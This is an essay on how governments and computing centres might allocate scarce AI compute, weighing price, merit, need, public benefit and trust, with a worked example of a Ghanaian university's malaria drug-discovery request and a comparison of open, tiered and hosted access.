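The simplest way to allocate scarce computing is to sell it to whoever will pay. Selling is quick, needs no committee, discourages buyers from wasting machine time and raises money for more chips. But what buyers can pay depends mostly on how rich they are. By Epoch AI's cost figures for American data centres, 100 H100s cost about $1 million a year to own and run. An advertising company can easily spend that on slightly better predictions of what people will click, while a malaria laboratory with a much more useful project can't.

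The usual alternative is to allocate computing time by scientific merit, as Australia's National Computational Merit Allocation Scheme does. Experts can then reject a badly designed experiment before it uses a million GPU-hours. But past access improves an applicant's chances of future access. Dahan and colleagues advise applicants to show experience at a scale similar to their request, which a team that has never had access to a large machine can't do. NAIRR's start-up projects partly solve this by letting a new team run tests and collect evidence for a bigger proposal.

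Allocation by need would send computing where it makes the most difference. A thousand GPU-hours hardly matter to Google but could support a year of research at a small college. NAIRR makes need one of its criteria. However, applicants can exaggerate their need, and a needy team without a programmer may leave the machine idle. Intel's checklist for Loihi loans has the opposite fault of favouring groups that already have the skills.

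A government can also ask what the public will get in return. NAIRR requires teams to make their research products openly available, so people outside those teams benefit too. Public benefit is harder to judge in advance, because nobody can reliably predict which basic research will matter. The judgement can also become political. NSF points out that NAIRR fits the White House's plan for AI, and a later administration might have different priorities.

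Finally, an owner can favour people it trusts. EBRAINS does this with its list of institutions, and the European Commission's *User access policy* for its research cloud sets each user's limits by role and affiliation. Trust is the only one of the five grounds that deals directly with misuse. But affiliation is weak evidence that a person can be trusted. Checking it would admit a malicious employee of a famous university and leave an honest scientist at an unknown one waiting for a committee's decision.

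Trustworthiness works better as a condition of access than as a way to rank applicants, because a very trustworthy team with a dull idea shouldn't beat a sufficiently trustworthy one with a good idea. Merit, need and public benefit can then decide the order among teams that meet the safety requirements for their projects. Charging makes sense for any remaining capacity, or for companies that can afford it.

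### A university asks for computing to find drugs

Suppose a university in Ghana asks for 500 H100s for six months to train models that predict which molecules could treat malaria. At 40% utilisation, the job would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would cost about $2.5 million by the same American figures.

The models would also have to predict which molecules are poisonous, so that the team could avoid them. Someone else could use the same predictions to look for poisons. In 2022, scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity, and that in less than six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't make any of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than finding its formula.

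The university would probably be ruled out if access depended on ability to pay. It might also do badly on merit if the reviewers wanted proof that the team had used hundreds of GPUs before. It would do well on need, and on public benefit, since malaria kills mostly poor people and drug companies have little to gain from treating them. The university might not be on anyone's list of trusted institutions, so the host would have to find out more, perhaps by checking its laboratory's safety record and speaking to scientists who have worked with it.

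The university would have trouble getting access to a public machine, however good its proposal. NAIRR requires all participants to be in the United States, and the British, European and Indian schemes give priority to their own residents. EBRAINS accepts foreign users, but its neuromorphic machines are for brain research and couldn't train the models. The university's realistic choices are a commercial cloud, a foreign partner who applies on its behalf, or a grant that pays for GPUs.

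### Open, tiered and hosted access

Under open access, the university would get its GPUs after only a basic identity check and could publish everything. The case for this is stronger than it might seem, because the 2022 experiment needed no large cluster and AlphaFold took only the equivalent of about 70 hours on one H100. Refusing the university 500 GPUs would therefore mostly stop the malaria project, without preventing a chemist from designing toxins.

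The larger run is risky because a model trained on far more chemistry data might predict the effect of an unfamiliar molecule much more accurately, or suggest one that is easier to make. Nobody knows in advance how large the improvement would be. Under NAIRR's rule on open results, a team would have to publish its model even if the improvement turned out to be large, unless the programme made an exception.

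Under tiered access, requests for more computing face more checks. The American ACCESS programme, which allocates time on NSF-funded machines, already works this way. NJEdge (2026), a New Jersey university network, says ACCESS approves most requests in under 24 hours, while the largest requests require a ten-page proposal and a panel review. According to ACCESS's policies, staff who run the machines also review requests. These checks exist to prevent waste, but a programme could add safety questions at the upper tiers without slowing the many small users.

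At 2.2 million GPU-hours, the university's request would get the full review. A model the size of AlphaFold needs about one thirty-thousandth as much computing and would fall in the lowest tier. Any threshold low enough to flag such a model would also flag ordinary student projects, so the amount of computing is a poor sign of danger in biology. A better rule would select projects for review by subject, such as predicting toxicity or designing viruses, and use the amount of computing only to decide how thorough the review should be.

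Tiers have another weakness if the programme counts GPU-hours. A chip that is ten times as fast does ten times as much work in an hour, so the same tier allows larger projects as hardware improves. Counting operations instead would avoid this.

With hosted access, the university would log in to a machine that stays with its owner. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee offers this kind of access to its supercomputers. Under the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *PI Agreement* (2024), a project leader must report any change in the work so that the laboratory can reconsider export controls, and the laboratory refuses applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Many more countries, including China, face restrictions on buying advanced chips. A host can accept users from more countries than a seller can supply because it keeps control of the machine.

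But the host loses control of the finished model once the team downloads its weights. To keep control, the host would have to keep the weights and let researchers send questions to the model. The host could then refuse a series of questions that looked like a search for poisons.

The university would have good reasons to dislike that arrangement. The host would see the university's most promising molecules before they could be patented, and might be a competitor or share them with one. A secure area of the machine, like the one NAIRR already includes for private federal data, could reduce this problem. The host could also withdraw access halfway through the work, as Intel can with Loihi, or its government could change the rules.

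For this project, the best choice is hosted access with a safety review and firm commitments from both the host and the university. The host would keep the weights of the toxicity model but let the university publish its malaria results and own the molecules. An independent panel, including chemists and some members from outside the host's country, would review the project before it began and settle disputes. The host would guarantee access for all six months unless it found evidence of misuse.

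This would only control the extra ability that the large model provides. A determined chemist could still train a small toxicity model on a single GPU, so checks on who buys dangerous chemicals and laboratory equipment would probably prevent more harm than any rule about computing. The host's review could also become a formality. Issues in Science and Technology pointed out in 2018 that self-regulation by companies and universities had not been shown to change or stop troubling research. The panel should therefore include people who don't work for the host.

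### Wide access and concentrated power

Fairness is one reason to widen access to computing. Another is that outsiders can't easily check what AI companies say about their models if a few of them own nearly all the computing. NAIRR supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that lets researchers study the internal computations of large language models. Such research can find dangers that a company has missed or would prefer not to publicise.

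Depending on a few suppliers also gives those suppliers influence over what research gets done. Companies provide some of NAIRR's resources, and every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines. NAIRR evidently recognises the problem, because it lets applicants ask to hide their proposals from the companies, but only if they forgo the companies' resources. Donated computing can also become unavailable quickly. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

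When a few states control the supply of AI chips, any of their governments can deny chips not only to a rival's army but also to a university whose country voted against it in a trade dispute. Poor countries are less able than rich ones to challenge such a decision because they have no chips or factories to bargain with.

Wide access also increases the number of people who could do something terrible, and it might take only one. Computing power can be easier to monitor when fewer companies hold it, since inspectors can visit ten companies more easily than ten thousand. This argument is strong for the very largest training runs but much weaker for the amounts of computing power that public programmes hand out. A team with five H100s can do little that a criminal couldn't do with an open-weight model and a rented server.

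Governments can greatly expand public access for projects that use between one and a few thousand GPUs without making it much easier to build the most dangerous models. Even if NAIRR had ten times as many H100s, it would need all of them for seven months to do 10^26 operations, and no team could secretly train a leading model while hundreds of others were waiting for the same machine. The exception is specialised work in areas such as biology, where reviewing projects by subject is more useful than keeping computing scarce.

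Public computing does very little to offset the power of the largest companies directly. Even the expanded NAIRR would have only about a sixth of the computing power of Huawei's site. Its value would be in supporting independent research and training people who don't have to work for the companies they study.

### Whether efficient chips ease the shortage

More efficient chips help a computing centre that cannot get more power. If Australia's centres doubled their output on the same electricity, they could offer twice as many hours, but the 2026 applicants asked for nearly three times the current number. Demand would probably rise too, because researchers get the hours free and nothing discourages them from asking for more the next year.

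Electricity matters more in many poorer countries, where it is expensive or unreliable. If a country's electricity cost three times as much as in the United States and other costs were the same, energy's share of a data centre's cost would rise from 7% to about 18%. Halving the energy per operation would then cut the total cost by 9%, but most universities still could not afford the remaining 91%.

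The reliability of the electricity supply could matter more than its price. A site with the 500 H100s in the Ghanaian example would draw about 850 kilowatts. If the whole site were ten times as efficient, it would draw 85 kilowatts, which a generator or a modest solar installation with batteries could provide. The university could then run its own machine through power cuts, if it could afford to buy one and find people to maintain it.

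Brain-inspired chips are unlikely to fill the gap in AI training. Vogginger and colleagues cite a test in which SpiNNaker 2 used an eighteenth of the energy of a data-centre GPU for language modelling, but with a specialised type of network. They also note that nearly every developer of such chips has its own software. A small laboratory that learned to use one developer's chip would have to learn new software to use another's, and its students would find more jobs if they knew how to program a GPU.

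Small firms and poorer countries will benefit sooner from efficient inference. A clinic without a reliable internet connection could run a small open-weight model on a battery-powered device, without a committee having to approve each use. The developer would still have chosen what the model learned, and if it had left out the language the clinic's patients speak, the clinic would need enough computing to train the model further. This takes far less computing than building a model from scratch, so a public programme could provide it to many applicants at once.
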